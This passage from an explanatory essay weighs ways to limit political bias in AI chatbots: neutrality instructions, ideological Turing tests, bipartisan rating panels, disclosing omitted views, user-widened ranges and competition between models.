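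A much simpler measure is to tell the model to be neutral. Westwood and his colleagues found that this made answers look less slanted, especially to Republicans, and that people trusted those answers more. The answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful" more often. The instruction helps with tone and with obvious one-sidedness on value questions, but it doesn't help the model tell an open question from a settled one, and it could encourage false balance on vaccines. Hall also warns that neutral answers may reinforce the status quo, which is the left's complaint.

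### Testing whether each side gets a fair statement

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the *Ideological Turing Test*, in which people try to explain an opposing view so well that its supporters can't tell them from one of their own. To test a chatbot, researchers could show supporters of the death penalty two short arguments for it, one by a real supporter and one by the model, and ask which is which. With 100 judges, about 40 to 60 correct answers would be consistent with guessing, so the model would pass.

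The test would catch caricatures, such as a case for the death penalty that mentions only revenge. Like Hess's standard for classrooms, it leaves the judgement to people who hold the view. But language models are very good at imitation, and one could probably pass as a flat-earther too, so the test can't determine which views a developer should include. Passing also shows only that the model can state a view well when asked, and its ordinary answers may still leave that view out.

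### Politically mixed panels

Wu and Bodhwani propose that several groups judge which views are defensible, and these groups could be supporters of different parties. Brookings similarly recommends that companies recruit people with more varied politics and backgrounds to rate replies for preference training. Mixed groups would prevent one party's supporters from setting the boundary alone, and might notice omissions that a like-minded team would miss.

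Much depends on how the panel votes. One rule excludes a view only when most members from both parties call it indefensible. Neither party can then remove the other's sincere moral positions, so this rule suits value questions. On factual questions, however, it would let either party protect its favourite false claims, and all ten claims in the earlier example might stay in. A second rule admits a view only if both parties approve it. This makes false claims easier to exclude, but it also lets each party veto the other's reasonable views. A panel would therefore need to judge facts by evidence and use the first rule only for values.

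Neither rule helps someone whose views no party holds. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans might include no one who wants to abolish prisons or who thinks voting is religiously wrong. Adding such people means deciding which small groups get a seat, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

### Saying what the answer leaves out

A model could tell users which views it omitted and why. An answer about immigration policy might end with "This leaves out the claim that immigrants commit most crime in the United States, because data on arrests and prisons contradict it." A user who disagrees can then examine that reason and ask for the data. Someone who had never heard the claim learns that it exists and that it is false.

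This fixes the problem that users rarely notice when a view is missing. It also makes bias easier to prove, since a critic could collect the stated reasons and check whether the model applies a stricter standard of evidence to one side. Budak, a University of Michigan professor who studies technology and polarisation, made a related request when she told Schaul that clarity about companies' values would help.

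A model can't list every omission, so someone still chooses which ones to mention. It also can't report a view that its developers never thought of, which is the most worrying kind of omission for minorities. Repeating false claims to reject them might also spread them, so it seems best to mention only those the user is likely to have seen.

### Letting users widen the range

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would try to make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but that the solution was to let users personalise it, because people mean different things by "neutral". Personalising it could mean shifting the range of views, so that a conservative user gets conservative answers, or widening it, so that a user who found three positions on gun control too few could ask for six, including unpopular ones.

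Widening the window is the better control, because it adds views without removing the ones the user dislikes. Someone curious about prison abolition could find a serious case for it even if the default answer left abolition out. Factual claims would need different treatment, because no setting should present a refuted claim as a reasonable view.

The default would still matter most because people seldom change settings, and those with the narrowest views may be the least likely to ask for more positions. The company would also write the longer list, so a user who distrusts its choice of three positions may not trust a list of six either.

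### Competition between models

If several companies drew different boundaries, no single company would decide what counts as reasonable. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall considers that this could become either a healthy market of informed political views or a media system controlled by billionaires. He told Harrison that a choice of models would lower the stakes because people would feel less coerced, but he wondered whether it is good for people to choose an AI that only tells them what they already believe.

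Competition is most useful to people who consult more than one model. If they ask both Grok and Claude about a tax proposal, they may notice an argument that one model left out. People who use only Arya get only its boundary, and its answers are also unreliable. When Brookings asked it each quiz question three times, its answers varied on 42.5 per cent of the questions.

Chatbots may also vary less than the number of companies suggests. The Post found that even chatbots marketed as conservative leaned left. The eight models in OvertonBench together missed almost a third of the viewpoints, and new companies' models trained on similar text may well miss the same ones.
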